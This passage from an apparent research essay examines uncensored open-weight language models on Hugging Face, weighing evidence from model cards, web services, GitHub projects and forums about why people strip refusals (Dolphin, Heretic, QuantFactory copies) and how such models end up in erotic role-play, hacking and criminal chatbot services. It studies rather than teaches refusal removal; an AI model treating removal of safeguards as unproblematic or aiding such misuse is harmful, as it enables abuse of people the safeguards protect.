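Lin and colleagues compared what the web services offered with the declared functions of the models behind them. They found a close match for 47 of the 55 services they call malicious (85%). A service for erotic role-play, for example, usually ran on a model whose tags or description mentioned it.

This match is the best evidence that the cards contain real information. Some of it would occur by chance, because adult role-play is a common label and most of the services used several models. Still, people who build services seem to choose models partly by what uploaders advertise, so uploaders have a practical reason to be accurate about what their models do, though not about why they publish them.

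The match may not hold elsewhere, because each place overrepresents the people who gather there. Only 92 of the 1,643 GitHub projects, or 6%, were for adult role-play or storytelling, compared with 37 of the 52 web services for role-play alone. Two of the seven directories that Lin and colleagues searched list only adult chatbots, which must have raised the share among web services. GitHub attracts people who write software, many of whom want chatbots and document tools. Users on r/LocalLLaMA discussed horror stories and erotic role-play, and defended erotic role-play as a safer outlet than conventional pornography.

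### The alterer, the copier and the user

The people who alter, copy and use a published model have different aims. Those who alter it want it to refuse less, for whatever reason. Those who copy it want it in a format that more people can run. Users want an answer, a story or a piece of code.

Lin and colleagues studied an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users. The Dolphin project had altered two models to remove refusals, and QuantFactory, an account that compresses models, had published smaller copies. The company running the service used those copies under new names, apparently to hide where they came from. Its customers would have seen neither Dolphin's argument about who should control a model nor anything QuantFactory wrote. A reader could not have learned from Dolphin's model cards what those customers wanted.

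What someone did to a model sometimes shows what they intended it for. Lin and colleagues found 637 models whose makers list their training data. Of these, 183 were trained on data with the refusals and moralizing filtered out, and 454 on data with harmful content. The team defines harmful data broadly, including text collected from role-play sites, so many makers of those 454 models may have wanted only livelier erotica. Training a model on working malware is much clearer evidence of intent than anything its maker writes on the model card.

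People who publish copies of models do so mostly for convenience. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes a growing group of intermediaries on Hugging Face who compress and adapt models for efficiency and artistic expression. Even an account that picks models for words such as "uncensored", as Triangle104 did, may only be following demand.

Users' intent matters most for harm and is the hardest to observe. Application builders make it even harder to observe, because they both use a model and supply it to others. Of the GitHub projects that 10a Labs found, 110 mention the messaging service Telegram, where people can talk to a bot without installing anything or knowing which model it runs on.

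### From lawful reasons to harmless models

Many makers give lawful reasons for publishing uncensored models. Several kinds of evidence show that fiction and role-play are popular, which suggests that many of these makers are telling the truth. A defender might argue that the models are mostly harmless because most makers give lawful reasons.

The conclusion still doesn't follow. Anyone can download the file, so users may not share the purpose of the person who altered the model. Nor does a high proportion of lawful users show that the model does little harm. Suppose a model has 100,000 users and 99% of them use it lawfully. The other 1,000 could still do serious damage, or almost none, depending on how much the model adds to what they could already do.

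Lawful reasons still make it unlikely that most makers set out to supply criminals. They also suggest that some makers would cooperate with limits that don't interfere with their own purpose. For example, a novelist who uses a model to write fiction loses little if it won't write malware.

### From malicious tools to malicious makers

Malicious applications of a model are not evidence that its creators are malicious, though critics can treat them that way. Thirty percent of the GitHub projects in the study by 10a Labs use Dolphin models, so some of the malicious projects probably do too. But 10a Labs attributes the models' popularity mainly to Ollama, which offers them by default. That convenience appeals equally to people who want to summarise documents and people who want to write malware.

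If harmful uses of a model showed that its developer's stated reasons were false, they would show the same about developers who never removed a model's refusals. EleutherAI trained GPT-J-6B in 2021, and sellers on underground forums have claimed that their criminal chatbots run on it. Somebody else retrained one of EleutherAI's small Pythia models on a dictator's speeches and writings, and the result produced racist text on request. When Linåker and colleagues interviewed 14 projects, EleutherAI's developer described wanting to give researchers access to models and make results reproducible. The criminal chatbots give no good reason to think this was a lie. Of the web services that offer uncensored models, 71% also let users choose a closed model or one with safeguards.

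How a model is used sometimes reveals its maker's intent. Lin and colleagues found companies that trained their own uncensored models and ran services on them. Because the same company made both, the service shows what it wanted the model for, though a hacking service may still be meant for authorised testers. A maker who advertises a model for attacks also makes their intent fairly clear, unless the name is a joke.

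Makers can also be responsible for harm they didn't want. Someone who publishes a model for fiction, learns that people use it to abuse others, and continues without changing anything has accepted that use. This criticism is serious, but it depends on what the maker knew and could have done, which a model card or a list of applications doesn't show.

### Who publishes and who stays private

All the evidence about makers' reasons comes from people who chose to publish, and hobbyists are probably more likely to do so than criminals. Publishing under a lasting username brings followers, thanks, donations and requests, which a hobbyist who enjoys the work would value. Someone who alters a model to commit fraud gains almost nothing by uploading it and creates a public record.

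An invented example shows how much this could distort the results. Suppose that 10,000 people alter a model, and 1,000 of them intend to use it for crime. If one in ten of the other 9,000 publishes the result on Hugging Face, but only one in a hundred of the criminals does, the site will have 900 harmless makers and 10 criminal ones. Even someone who knew the intentions of every maker on the site would find that only about 1% were criminals, compared with 10% of everyone who altered the model.

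Uploaders also know the site's rules, so someone with a forbidden purpose can leave it off the card. Hugging Face has removed at least one model that advertised offensive hacking while leaving up a similar one that didn't. The reasons given on the remaining cards therefore look more lawful than the full set of reasons people have had. Some uploaders instead make their models sound worse than they are, choosing menacing names because they find them funny.

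Underground forums have the opposite bias. A researcher who searches them will find people interested in crime but learn nothing about the far larger number who may be using the same models to write stories. Combining the forums with Hugging Face doesn't cancel the two biases, because nobody knows how many people each source represents.

By early March 2026, about 180 accounts had published models made with Heretic, judging by figures from 10a Labs. There is no comparable figure for people who altered models and published nothing, because the program runs on its users' own computers.
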